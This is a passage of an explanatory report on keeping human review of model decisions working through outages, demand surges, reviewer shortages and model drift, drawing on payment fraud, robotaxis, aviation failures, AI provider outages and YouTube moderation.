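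Outsiders can also abuse a default they can predict. If a fraud ring learns that payments go through when they aren't reviewed in time, it can fill the queue with hundreds of odd-looking small payments and then send a large one. Blocking every unreviewed payment would prevent this, but a malicious competitor could then stop a shop's sales by filling the queue. Setting the default by payment amount is a reasonable compromise, since it limits what an attacker can gain from a full queue.

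### Whether to act or hold

Whether to act without a review or hold the case depends on the expected wait. Suppose that acting carries a 10% chance of losing $100, and that holding costs $1 a minute, perhaps because a delivery driver is waiting. Acting then has an expected cost of $10, the same as holding for ten minutes. The company should hold the case if a reviewer is expected to be free in four minutes, which would cost $4, but act if the expected wait is 30 minutes, which would cost $30.

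This assumes a free and perfect review. If the reviewer costs $4 and leaves a 3% chance of the loss, the review saves only $3 overall, so holding is worthwhile for waits of up to three minutes, and even the four-minute wait is too long.

Waits also vary, and the company can use the time a case has already waited to estimate how much longer it will take. Suppose nine in ten late reviewers are back within two minutes, while the tenth has gone home and nobody will take over for an hour. If reviews are again free and perfect, the average wait is 7.8 minutes, so holding until someone answers costs $7.80, compared with $10 for acting at once. But if nobody has answered after two minutes, the remaining wait is 58 minutes. The best policy is to hold for two minutes and then act, which costs $2 for every case plus $10 for one case in ten, or $3 on average. A time limit is therefore often better than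 always holding or always acting at once, and the company can set it from its own records of how long late reviews take. The queueing formula for reserve capacity doesn't help here, because it assumes that all ten reviewers are at work.

Expected cost is also a poor guide when the company couldn't survive the possible loss or a customer couldn't recover from it. Holding or stopping may then be right even if acting has the lower expected cost.

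### A stop that is safe for one machine

A moving car can't wait for an answer, so engineers of automated vehicles have had to define a safe stop. Their term, the minimal risk condition, comes from J3016, the standard in which the engineering body SAE International sets out the levels of driving automation. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in a British standards glossary, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that a driver or an automated system brings the vehicle to in order to reduce the risk of a collision. Despite the name, this definition doesn't require the risk to be as low as possible.

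How a vehicle should stop depends on the road and the fault. In BSI's examples, a car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might move to the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow shuttle with a broken forward sensor in a city might halt immediately. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements and tests for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop in the lane, neither of which includes pulling over. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) discusses the concept's ambiguity. The industry is still working on the vocabulary, and in December 2025 it produced a taxonomy of stopped conditions, SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025).

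The BSI definition concerns one vehicle at a time, but when two automated cars stop as their designers intended, the second can do far more harm than the first. Suppose a street has two lanes in one direction, each able to carry 800 cars an hour, and 700 cars an hour arrive. If one automated car stops in its lane, the other lane can carry all the traffic. If a second stops beside it, both lanes are blocked, and within five minutes nearly 60 cars are stuck behind them, perhaps along with an ambulance.

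A fault in a shared map, network or software update can stop a whole fleet, and all the cars then need help at once. Independent faults would rarely stop even two cars side by side. If a remote assistant takes five minutes to get a car moving, ten assistants need 100 minutes to free 200 cars. San Francisco had a version of this problem in December 2025, when Waymo's robotaxis stalled.

Some machines have no safe way to stop. On 13 November 2026, a network failure led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to halt departures nationwide. Aircraft at the gate could wait, but about 3,500 were already in the air, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, and controllers had to guide them down with whatever radios and radar still worked.

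Holding payments has the same weakness on a smaller scale. A shop can hold one doubtful order for half an hour and lose little, but if it holds every order, it is effectively closed. The cost of $1 a minute in the act-or-hold comparison therefore applies only to a case held alone, and a company should recalculate it for times when every case is on hold.

### Handing control to a person in a hurry

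A machine that can't stop safely by itself has to pass control to a person quickly. J3016 allows this at Level 3, where the car drives itself under set conditions while a person stays ready to take over on request. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* explains that a Level 3 car may be able to stop safely in some situations, such as beside an empty shoulder, but isn't guaranteed to do so in all of them.

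*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how long people need to take over from an automated car. The studies' average times ranged from about 0.7 seconds to nearly 20, with an overall mean of about 2.7. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car covers 81 metres in 2.7 seconds and 600 metres in 20.

Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had no phone in their hands and nothing else to look at, and when the request to take over came as a sound or vibration instead of only a light. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* reports no consistent effect of age. A review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, associates take-over alerts with 65% shorter take-over times and head-up displays with 15% shorter ones.

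These figures probably make handover look safer than it is. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the meta-analysis used average takeover times, so some participants took much longer, and collisions happen among those slow responses. The averages don't help much with design questions such as how many seconds of warning a car must give, because a warning long enough for the average driver is too short for many others. The meta-analysis also didn't measure how well people drove after taking over.

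### Air France 447

In one well-known accident, the handover failed even though it took almost no time. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with two co-pilots at the controls and the captain resting. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators (BEA), reconstructs what happened.

Ice crystals blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and their readings no longer matched. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. One co-pilot took the controls within seconds and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. BEA lists these destabilising inputs among the causes, along with the crew's failure to connect the lost airspeed readings with the relevant procedure and their late recognition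 that the aircraft had left its flight path.

AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* recounts that the aircraft stalled less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, before the captain returned. In the stall, the wings no longer produced enough lift to keep the aircraft flying. The readings recovered after about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall, and the pilot kept the nose up for most of the descent. The aircraft hit the Atlantic about four minutes and 20 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. All 216 passengers and 12 crew members died, according to AeroSafety World (2012).

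The accident shows that a person can take the controls without understanding the situation, and that one fault can both disable the machine and mislead the person who replaces it. A payment company could easily have the same problem. If its model shuts down because a data feed is broken, the reviewers who take over will be reading from the same feed.

The crash is weak evidence about AI models themselves. The autopilot was a conventional control system with no learned behaviour, and it disconnected as its designers intended. It also signalled that it had disconnected, whereas a model with faulty inputs may keep giving confident answers. The crash doesn't show how often handovers fail either, because other crews had met the same fault and landed safely. AVweb reports that neither co-pilot had any training in flying by hand at high altitude, so automation can't have dulled that skill. Unlike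 the crew, most reviewers can hold a case while they work out what is wrong.

### When the model disappears

When the model stops answering, every case goes to the reviewers. In the running example, 1,000 cases arrive an hour and the ten reviewers together can decide 100, so the backlog grows by 900 an hour. Most of these payments are ordinary and might take two minutes each instead of six, but even at that speed the team could decide only 300 an hour.

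After a two-hour outage, 1,800 cases are waiting. If the model works through them, it decides about 1,656 almost immediately and defers the usual 8%, or 144, to the reviewers. The reviewers can handle 20 cases an hour beyond their normal 80, so they clear the deferred cases in about seven hours. If the company required people to decide all 1,800, they would need 90 hours.

At two minutes a case, replacing the model would take at least 34 people to handle 1,000 cases an hour. Keeping 24 more people on standby around the clock at $40 an hour would cost about $8.4 million a year. It is more sensible to plan which cases the ten reviewers should take when the model fails. If the largest 100 payments in each hour carry half the money, reviewing those protects half the money even though 90% of cases go unreviewed. A simple rule or an older model can decide the rest, but the older model mustn't defer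 more than 10% of cases. If it deferred 20%, it would send people 200 cases an hour, twice what they can handle.

Hospitals plan for a similar failure. When a hospital loses its electronic records, staff typically switch to paper forms, consult a read-only copy of recent records and enter the paper notes into the system afterwards. In a long outage the hospital may postpone routine operations and send ambulances elsewhere. This is only partly reassuring for a deferral system, because the hospital's computer stored information and passed on orders, while most of the decisions were made by doctors and nurses, who are still on the ward when it fails. A company that has kept only ten reviewers has no such people to fall back on. It can still copy the hospital's preparations by keeping a recent offline copy of customers' histories, a written order of priority, and a way to record decisions so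 that the model doesn't repeat them when it is running again.

### A provider's outage and the companies that depended on it

OpenAI had a long outage of this kind that began at 11:36 p.m. Pacific time on 9 June 2025. According to OpenAI, a routine update to its servers' operating system restarted a network service, and many servers lost their connections. At the peak, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of requests from other companies' software failed. Full recovery took more than 15 hours, partly because engineers had no emergency tool for restoring the connections quickly.

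During OpenAI's outage, the customer-service company Zendesk had errors and delays in features that relied on OpenAI, and its engineers could only wait. Zendesk dated the end of the incident to the following afternoon, about 33 hours after the start, although this includes time spent waiting for OpenAI to confirm the recovery. *Fin AI Agent degraded performance* (2025), by another customer-service company, Intercom, describes 18 minutes of slowness and errors on the morning of the outage, after which Intercom switched its AI agent, Fin, to another provider. Intercom didn't name the provider that failed, but the errors began within minutes of the worst part of OpenAI's outage.

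Software can retry requests that fail during a partial outage. If a quarter of requests fail at random, allowing up to three attempts reduces the failures to 1.6%, but it also sends 31% more requests to a provider that is already short of capacity. If every customer does this, the retries can prolong the outage, so a system should limit them and then use its fallback.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of such incidents at Microsoft. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, analysed 156 serious incidents at a provider of large language models. About 60% were failures of the software that runs the models. Monitoring systems detected about 74% of the incidents automatically, and engineers ended many by sending traffic elsewhere or adding capacity. These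 findings are a reason to use a second provider as a fallback, because a network fault or a timeout at one company needn't affect another.

Switching on the fallback can break the route to people. In April 2026 a database column at Intercom (2026) reached the largest number it could hold, and Fin, its AI agent, stopped answering American customers for about an hour. The waiting conversations stayed in an inbox where each client company's staff could take them. Engineers then turned off writes to the faulty table so that Fin could answer again, but for another 40 minutes Fin couldn't transfer customers who asked for a person. A monitor that checked only whether Fin was answering would have reported a recovery during those 40 minutes.

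Cases can also remain stalled after the model recovers. After another Fin outage later that month, Intercom found that stalled conversations resumed only when the customer wrote again or an administrator restarted them. A payment system needs a list of every case that was open when the model stopped, or some customers will wait indefinitely for a decision.

### Backups that fail together

A second provider is a useful fallback only if it works when the first one fails. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at about the same time. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several companies, also had problems, which it blamed on those at Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error, and SpaceX attributed Grok's to a computing centre in Memphis. CircleID's *ChatGPT,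 Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the providers had identified no common cause, so the overlap may have been a coincidence. One outage can also contribute to another if enough users move to the service that still works.

Buyers often cannot see which dependencies their AI services share. Two services may rent servers from the same cloud company, which may also host a login system or payment gateway that both need. When part of Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, the failure also disrupted Zendesk's services. Zendesk's *Service Incident October 20th 2025* (2025) describes a backlog of data that took hours to process after service returned. Switching to a second model would not have helped a company whose own customer records were stored in the failed part of the cloud.

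American air traffic control has had several recent common-cause failures, which officials have not linked to AI. In the November 2026 ground stop, a contractor's technician was installing a router at a site in Arkansas. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told Congress that the technician forced the change through without knowing about a fault in the primary fibre line, and that a flood of signals then spread over the backup copper line (Texas Public Radio, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026). The contractor, L3Harris, described an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent upgrade from copper to fibre. In *When nobody checks the work*, Roda identifies a weakness compatible with both accounts, that the FAA's backup communications ran on the same network. The instability reached 17 of the 22 main control centres.

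In Dallas in September 2025, two cut cables disabled the primary and secondary data paths. The FAA said its contractor had not ensured the redundancy worked, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop at Dallas*. Earlier that year at Newark, the second line didn't take over when the first one failed. The FAA's response was to add a third, according to CBN's *New Details About Newark Airport Snafus*. A third line helps if it takes a different route and somebody checks that it switches on, but otherwise it may fail with the other two.

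The payment company can list everything a decision needs, from the data feed to the reviewers' login, for the normal route and for the fallback. If an item on both lists fails, it can stop both routes.

### Testing the fallback

Organisations test fallbacks in three main ways. In a drill, people practise the procedure, such as using the written order of priority to decide payments. In fault injection, engineers deliberately break something, for example by making some of the model's answers time out, to see whether the fallback starts. In a timed restoration, they rebuild the service from its backups and measure how long it takes. OpenAI planned regular recovery drills after discovering during its 2025 outage that it lacked a tool it needed.

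A short drill would cause little disruption in the running example. If the company switches the model off for six minutes, 100 cases arrive, the reviewers decide ten and 90 wait. When the model returns, it defers about seven of these to the reviewers, who can clear them with their spare capacity in a little over 20 minutes. Starting with low-value payments would limit the damage if the fallback didn't work.

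The measurements should cover each step, because the delays add up. In the April 2026 failure, Intercom's alarm went off within three minutes and engineers knew the cause after about ten. They took another 36 minutes to switch off the faulty step, and full recovery came more than two hours after the start. Faster detection would have made little difference, so a drill at such a company should focus on how quickly engineers can apply an emergency switch and whether escalation still works afterwards.

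Passing a few tests is weak evidence that a fallback is reliable. If it works in ten drills out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 successes in a row, which is practical with frequent automatic tests but would take 59 years with an annual drill.

Tests also cover only the failures that somebody thought of. Intercom monitored for the kind of database limit that stopped Fin, and this monitoring had led to a successful repair the week before, but it didn't cover the type of database that held the faulty table. At the FAA, a drill that cleanly unplugged the primary line would probably have missed the danger, because by Bedford's account that line was faulty but not dead, and the trouble spread through the backup.

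Some evidence suggests that practice helps people. In the take-over studies, drivers who had already taken over once in the same experiment responded faster the next time. They may have learned what to do, or they may simply have expected another request. The result also covers only response speed minutes later, so it doesn't show whether practice improves the quality of a response a year later. The failures at Newark and Dallas show that backups can be useless without anyone noticing, but they don't show how many such faults a drill would have found.

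Drills are best justified as a way to find broken equipment and missing tools, because one failed test is enough to show the problem. The evidence that they help people make better decisions in a real emergency is much weaker. A company can gather some evidence of its own by including payments with known outcomes in each drill and recording how many the reviewers judge correctly without the model.

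## Sudden surges, staff losses and drops in model accuracy

A sudden rise in cases, loss of reviewers or drop in model accuracy can leave most deferred cases without a timely review. In the running example, the ten reviewers can decide 100 cases an hour and normally receive 80. If the number of payments doubled, they would receive 160 cases an hour. If five reviewers stayed at home, the other five could decide only 50. A less accurate model may send reviewers many more cases or no more than before, depending on whether its confidence also falls.

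One event can cause all of these shocks. In a snowstorm, more people shop online and send parcels to neighbours or pick-up points, while some reviewers can't get to work. The unusual addresses lower the model's confidence on many payments, so the deferral rate rises. Each case also takes longer, because the reviewers haven't seen this pattern before either and have to phone more customers.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in spring 2020 from a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Between the third week before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and the third week after, the number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. Wong and colleagues didn't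 measure whether the alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The additional alerts may therefore have been correct, but they would still have taken up nurses' time during a crisis.

### Surge and recovery

Suppose the deferral rate triples from 8% to 24% for one hour. The reviewers receive 240 cases and clear 100, which leaves 140 waiting. Demand then returns to 80 an hour, so the team has 20 cases an hour of spare capacity and takes seven hours to clear the backlog. In general,

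recovery time = backlog / (capacity − normal demand)

Extra capacity makes the backlog smaller and clears it faster. Twelve reviewers, who together can decide 120 cases an hour, would have 120 cases waiting when the surge ended and would clear them in three hours.

When several shocks coincide, their effects multiply. The table assumes that each shock lasts an hour and that everything then returns to normal:

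| Shock | Cases arriving | Cases cleared | Backlog | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of the ten reviewers are absent | 80 | 50 | 30 | 1.5 hours |
| Twice as many payments | 160 | 100 | 60 | 3 hours |
| Deferral rate of 24% | 240 | 100 | 140 | 7 hours |
| Deferral rate of 24%, nine minutes a case | 240 | 67 | 173 | 9 hours |
| All of these together | 480 | 33 | 447 | 22 hours |

If they happened on different days, the absences, the extra payments and the slow, uncertain cases would produce backlogs of 30, 60 and 173, a total of 263. On the same day, they produce a backlog of 447. If three reviewers left permanently, the other seven couldn't keep up with normal demand, so they would never clear any backlog.

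When cases have deadlines, the backlog also understates the damage. Suppose the deferral rate triples for an hour, a review is useful only if it starts within ten minutes, and reviewers take cases in order of arrival. If cases arrive at a steady pace, about 700 will miss the limit, and nearly 500 of those will arrive after the surge ends. The reviewers spend seven hours on cases that have already expired while newer ones expire in the queue.

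If the reviewers skip expired cases and leave them to the default, only about 123 cases miss the limit and the queue clears within an hour of the surge ending. At the earlier estimate of $30 per late case, this saves about $17,000 per surge without extra staff. Two more reviewers would then save only about $700 more per surge. Together they cost $80 an hour, so they would be worth hiring only if surges came more often than about once every nine hours.

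### Visible and silent drift

Reliability drift makes the model wrong more often at the same stated confidence. If its confidence also falls on many cases, the drift is visible because the deferral rate rises and the queue fills. At AI companies, automated monitors flag suspicious behaviour by AI agents and people investigate the flags. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes using a sudden increase in the time people take to review and fix problems as an alarm for governments, since it would suggest that those people are overloaded. Queue length gives an earlier warning, because a case that arrives at the end of the surge hour waits 84 minutes and the company can't record that wait until it is over.

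*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) proposes a way to keep the review queue stable. When the model's confidence falls, the system raises the error rate it permits until few enough cases qualify for review. This limits the queue but removes the warning that confidence has fallen, and the system accepts uncertain answers that it would previously have sent for review.

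In silent drift, the model's confidence stays high while its accuracy falls. The human review queue looks normal, and the extra errors go through unchecked. This can happen when a fraud ring learns to imitate regular customers or when equipment changes.

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested how well models defer to people on unfamiliar images. They trained models to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, using a set of about 101,000 photographs, and compared two learned deferral rules with five rules based on the model's own uncertainty. When they added noise to the images, one learned rule consistently deferred images the model would have classified correctly. Most of the uncertainty-based rules did better, but all were overconfident, and a slight change in the deferral threshold sometimes sent every image to a person.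 On photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data, none of the models was accurate enough to make testing deferral worthwhile.

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports slightly more encouraging results for models that label every pixel of an image. With heavy noise, blur and lower resolution, a score for how well the model's outline matched the correct one fell from 0.76 to 0.19 out of 1. The chance that a wrong pixel had a higher uncertainty than a right one fell only from 77% to 66%, where 50% would be guessing. The uncertainty figures were still informative, but so many pixels were wrong that deferring the most uncertain ones hardly helped. The paper recommends measuring this chance on a small set of labelled images and flagging whole images instead of pixels when it drops below about 70%. Similarly, a payment company could send all payments from an affected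 shop to reviewers instead of ranking them individually.

### Detecting silent drift with random audits

Random audits can reveal silent drift because they don't depend on the model's confidence. Suppose the model is normally wrong on 1% of the payments it decides itself, and reviewers audit 20 of these payments an hour around the clock. They will find about five errors a day, or about 14 if the error rate rises to 3%.

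These numbers vary by chance, so the company needs a threshold for when to investigate. If it investigates whenever the auditors find ten or more errors in a day, it has a 91% chance of noticing the change on the first full day. It will also have a false alarm about once every 40 days. But auditors miss some errors. Radiologists missed 30% of cancers when cancers were rare. If the auditors miss the same share of errors, they will find only about ten on the first full day, and the chance of noticing the change that day falls to a little over half.

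By the time the alarm goes off, the model may have made about 440 extra errors, which would cost $44,000 at $100 each. The audits cost about $1,900 a day in reviewers' time and use all the spare capacity of 20 cases an hour. At two audits an hour, gathering the same evidence would take ten days. A company that suspects drift also has to give more weight to recent audits than to last year's, because the older audits, though plentiful, no longer reflect the model's accuracy.

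### A threshold that follows the queue and the drift

Visible drift creates a dilemma, since a full queue is a reason to defer less and a failing model is a reason to defer more. Wang and Rachev, in *Operating Imperfect AI*, a preprint, work out how to balance the two. Their model of the system has two changing parts: the number of cases with the reviewers (waiting or under review) and the reliability regime, which is either stable or one of several degrees of drift. The regime changes at random. Each case arrives with a risk score between 0 and 1, and the best policy is to defer it when

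expected cost of the model's decision ≥ review cost + congestion price

The left side rises with the risk score and is higher during drift. The congestion price rises as the queue grows. The rule therefore reduces to a risk-score threshold for each combination of queue length and regime, and a company could store these thresholds in a lookup table.

Wang and Rachev call it "congestion shedding" when the threshold rises as the queue grows, and "safety buffering" when it falls during drift. The suspected account takeover is an example of congestion shedding because it stays with the model when a full queue adds a congestion price of $8. If drift lowers the model's accuracy on such payments from 80% to 70%, a review avoids $20 of expected errors instead of $10, so the payment should go to a reviewer even when the queue is full.

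Safety buffering doesn't always follow. If drift is likely to last, many more risky cases will arrive, so each place in the queue becomes more valuable. This raises the congestion price, and the increase could outweigh the model's extra errors. Wang and Rachev's proof assumes that, for every risk score, drift adds at least as much to the cost of the model's decision as to the congestion price. This is a strong assumption. In their numerical example, drift adds nothing to the cost of a case with a risk score of zero, so the assumption would hold only if drift never raised the congestion price. The threshold still fell during drift in that example, which suggests that safety buffering is more common than the proof shows.

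### The capacity limit

Wang and Rachev also identify a point beyond which no threshold is good enough. If an organisation limits the expected cost of the model's errors, that limit determines the smallest share of cases that reviewers must take in each regime. If the required reviews, averaged over all regimes, exceed the reviewers' capacity, any policy will either break the limit or let the queue grow forever unless the organisation adds reviewers or reduces the number of cases.

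Suppose the payment company's safety limit requires reviewing 8% of payments in stable times and 24% during drift. The company must then review an average of 80 cases an hour plus 160 times the share of time spent in drift. Ten reviewers can do this only if the system is in drift for less than an eighth of the time.

A company can stay within this limit and still review cases late. If drift lasts one day in every nine, the company is within the limit and the queue eventually clears. But 3,360 cases will be waiting at the end of the day of drift, and the last of them will wait about 34 hours. For card payments, that is as bad as having no review at all. A company with tight deadlines therefore has to test its capacity against its longest likely spell of drift as well as the average.

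### What the simulation adds

*Operating Imperfect AI* simulates a content-moderation team for 10,000 minutes. Ten tasks arrive per minute, and each of the five reviewers can handle 1.2 per minute. Model drift starts after 20 minutes on average, lasts five minutes, and doubles the loss from the model's errors.

| Policy | Average cost | Average cases with reviewers | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
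| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Threshold follows the queue | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Threshold follows the queue and the drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

Wang and Rachev emphasise that their full policy costs 55% less than a fixed threshold. Nearly all of that saving comes from adjusting to the queue. Accounting for the drift reduces the cost by only another 3.5%, but it cuts severe errors by almost half.

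The fixed threshold is also a poor benchmark. An average of 0.22 cases with reviewers implies that it deferred only about 3% of tasks and left the reviewers idle 96% of the time. With the published parameters, the Erlang C formula gives an average cost of about 22 for a fixed threshold of 0.28, which would defer 46% of tasks. That cost is lower than the supposedly optimal policy's, so the simulation or its description probably contains a mistake. The paper also gives the reviewers' total capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, but five reviewers at 1.2 tasks a minute each could handle only 6. The 55% saving is therefore not a reliable estimate of what a company would gain. The general results don't depend on the simulation, and congestion shedding agrees with older research on controlling admission to queues.

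A more practical difficulty is that the policy relies on the current regime always being known. Wang and Rachev suggest raising a drift alert when a statistical test detects a change in the incoming data. The test can detect a snowstorm, but it may miss fraud that looks like ordinary shopping. Audits are too slow to catch drift this brief, because 20 an hour is fewer than two in five minutes.

Reviewers' errors don't appear in the model's costs either, and drift may well make reviewers less accurate too. If their accuracy on account takeovers fell from 90% to 75% while the model's fell from 80% to 70%, a review would reduce the expected cost of errors by only $5. With a congestion price of $8, sending such payments to reviewers would cost more than it saved.

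### Switching policy for unfamiliar cases

Drift may affect only some cases, and applying one threshold to all of them is then imprecise. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) choose the deferral policy according to how uncertain the system is about each case. Learning to defer relies on estimates that are unreliable for cases unlike the training data, and the paper proposes two remedies.

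One remedy switches between two policies. If a bank-account application is unusual compared with both past frauds and past legitimate applications, the system sends it straight to a human expert, preferably the one with the best average record who still has room. Other applications go through ordinary learning to defer. The other remedy keeps a single policy but, as cases become less typical, moves the model's confidence towards 50% and its estimate of each expert towards that expert's past average. Both remedies keep the number of cases sent to each expert within that expert's limit.

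Pearson (2024), a thesis of the same title, gives detailed results for fraud detection. The tests used alerts from synthetic bank-account applications, as those of DeCCaF did. Pearson added random noise to 20% of the test cases and gave 40% of all cases to five simulated experts. A missed fraud cost 1 and a wrongly rejected customer 0.056. The table shows the cost per 100 cases:

| Noise | Switching policy | Adjusted confidence | Ordinary learning to defer | Unfamiliar cases to people, the rest to the model |
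|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical fields only | 5.06 | 4.93 | 5.07 | 5.36 |
| Low, all fields | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 |
| Medium, all fields | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 |
| High, all fields | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 |

Compared with ordinary learning to defer, switching reduced the cost by 18% with high noise and 7% with low noise, but made almost no difference when only numerical fields changed. Across a larger set of 500 test conditions, ordinary learning to defer usually beat the simpler rule in the last column when noise was mild and experts took at least 40% of cases. The simpler rule usually did better when noise was medium or high. Neither policy was best throughout, which supports the argument for switching.

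The switching policy did best with the most noise, probably because badly scrambled applications are the easiest to recognise as unfamiliar. It may do much worse against fraudsters who try to look normal. The simulated experts could take twice as many cases as the noise affected. The payment company's reviewers can take only 10% of payments, so if a shock made 20% of payments unfamiliar, they could review at most half of the unfamiliar ones. Because the experts were simulated, the tests can't show whether real people handle unfamiliar cases as well as the method assumes.

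When every case is unfamiliar, switching routing policy has the same effect as stopping the model. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of an environmental model, error rates at unfamiliar sites ranged from 33.6% to 82.8%, and a check for unfamiliar data sent every case to a person. The check didn't rank those cases by risk, so it lost most of its value when reviews were limited to a fixed quota. Making it more sensitive also raised the share of familiar cases it flagged from 1.2% to 16.6%. At 1,000 payments an hour, that would be 166 unnecessary reviews an hour, more than the ten reviewers could handle.

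### YouTube without its reviewers

In spring 2020, YouTube lost much of its reviewing capacity when the pandemic kept reviewers at home. Until then, software had flagged suspicious videos and people had usually decided whether to remove them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose to let the software remove more videos by itself rather than limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle. The company knew that the software would also remove some harmless videos.

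From April to June 2020, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, more than in any earlier quarter. Its software detected 95% of them first, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Removals more than tripled in violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy. To limit harm to people who had broken no rules, it mostly stopped issuing strikes (formal penalties against a channel) for videos that no person had reviewed, and it assigned more staff to appeals.

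Users appealed about 325,000 removals (International Business Times, *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos*), and YouTube restored about 160,000 of the videos (Search Engine Journal, *YouTube removed twice as many videos after switch to AI moderation*). Compared with the previous quarter, the number of appeals doubled and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%, so YouTube restored roughly four times as many videos.

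The number of mistakes was probably much higher than the 160,000 videos restored, because users appealed fewer than 3% of removals. YouTube says that in a normal quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged. Some of these would have stayed up anyway if the software removed only the videos it was surest about, but the restored videos can't account for all the errors. The figures show that appeals are a weak substitute for review before removal, but they don't show whether YouTube's choice was right, because it published no estimate of the harm that the removals prevented.

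By September, YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, a YouTube executive, told the Financial Times that people were needed for nuanced decisions on hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment, according to Tubefilter (2020). YouTube sent returning reviewers to the areas where they could make the most difference. According to YouTube's current help page *How YouTube reviews content*, in most cases the software only flags a video, and a person evaluates it before YouTube acts.

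### Choosing a response

The right response depends on which shock has occurred and how long it is likely to last. The fastest is load shedding, which means letting the model decide some cases that would normally go to a reviewer. Suppose that, in the surge of 240 cases, reviewers are 20 percentage points more accurate than the model and the average payment is $100. Each review then avoids $20 of expected errors and costs $4, so shedding 140 cases at random loses $16 per case, or $2,240 in total. If the company sheds the 140 smallest payments instead, and these average $30, it loses only $2 per case, or $280 in total.

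Shedding is safest when there are too many ordinary cases or too few reviewers, because the model is still as accurate as before. During drift, shedding gives the model more decisions when it is least reliable. The company can still shed small payments then, but it should check that fraudsters haven't noticed and started splitting large payments into small ones.

Slowing intake, for example by limiting how often a new customer can order, gives reviewers time to catch up. It doesn't reduce the work unless some customers give up, and customers may be no better off waiting before they submit a payment than after. Slowing intake is more useful against abuse, because a limit on orders per customer hardly affects honest shoppers but stops a fraud ring from flooding the queue.

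Calling in extra reviewers reduces neither sales nor accuracy if they are trained. Suppose the company calls ten more at the start of the surge and they arrive two hours later. By then the surge has been over for an hour and 120 cases are waiting. The team, now 20 reviewers, clears them in another hour, so it recovers two hours after the surge ends instead of seven. That is still too slow for most of the surge's cases if they are payments with a ten-minute deadline, but it may be enough for account applications, which can wait until the afternoon.

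If drift affects only one kind of case, the company can send all cases of that kind to reviewers instead of letting the model decide them. For example, it could send them every payment from a newly launched foreign card. The ten reviewers can handle the extra cases only if the affected category makes up no more than about 2% of all payments. If the category is larger, the company would also have to shed other cases, or refuse some of the affected payments until it has fixed the model.

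Stopping the model makes sense when it is doing more harm than good and something else can take over. The University of Michigan could pause its sepsis alerts because doctors and nurses were still watching the patients. A milder remedy is to silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* estimates would greatly reduce the number of alerts, although most of the remaining ones would still be false alarms. A payment model is much harder to stop, because the company would have to use the fallback it keeps for outages while it tested the model on recent cases with known outcomes.

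## The San Francisco robotaxi blockage of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco set off a surge of requests for human help from driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Many of the cars stood in traffic while they waited for an answer. Waymo's cars send hard questions to people much as the payment company's model does, but a waiting car also takes up part of the road.

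### How a Waymo car asks for help

Software in the car does all the driving. When it is unsure, it sends a question to a remote assistance agent, who might confirm that a junction is safe to cross or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software can use or reject the advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that agents don't drive the cars or watch them continuously, so the arrangement is closer to deferral than to supervision.

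Waymo gave more detail in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, which appears in the same file as Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, the reply from a driverless-truck company. Waymo wrote that agents answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the agent takes to think, but gave no exact figure. It added that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

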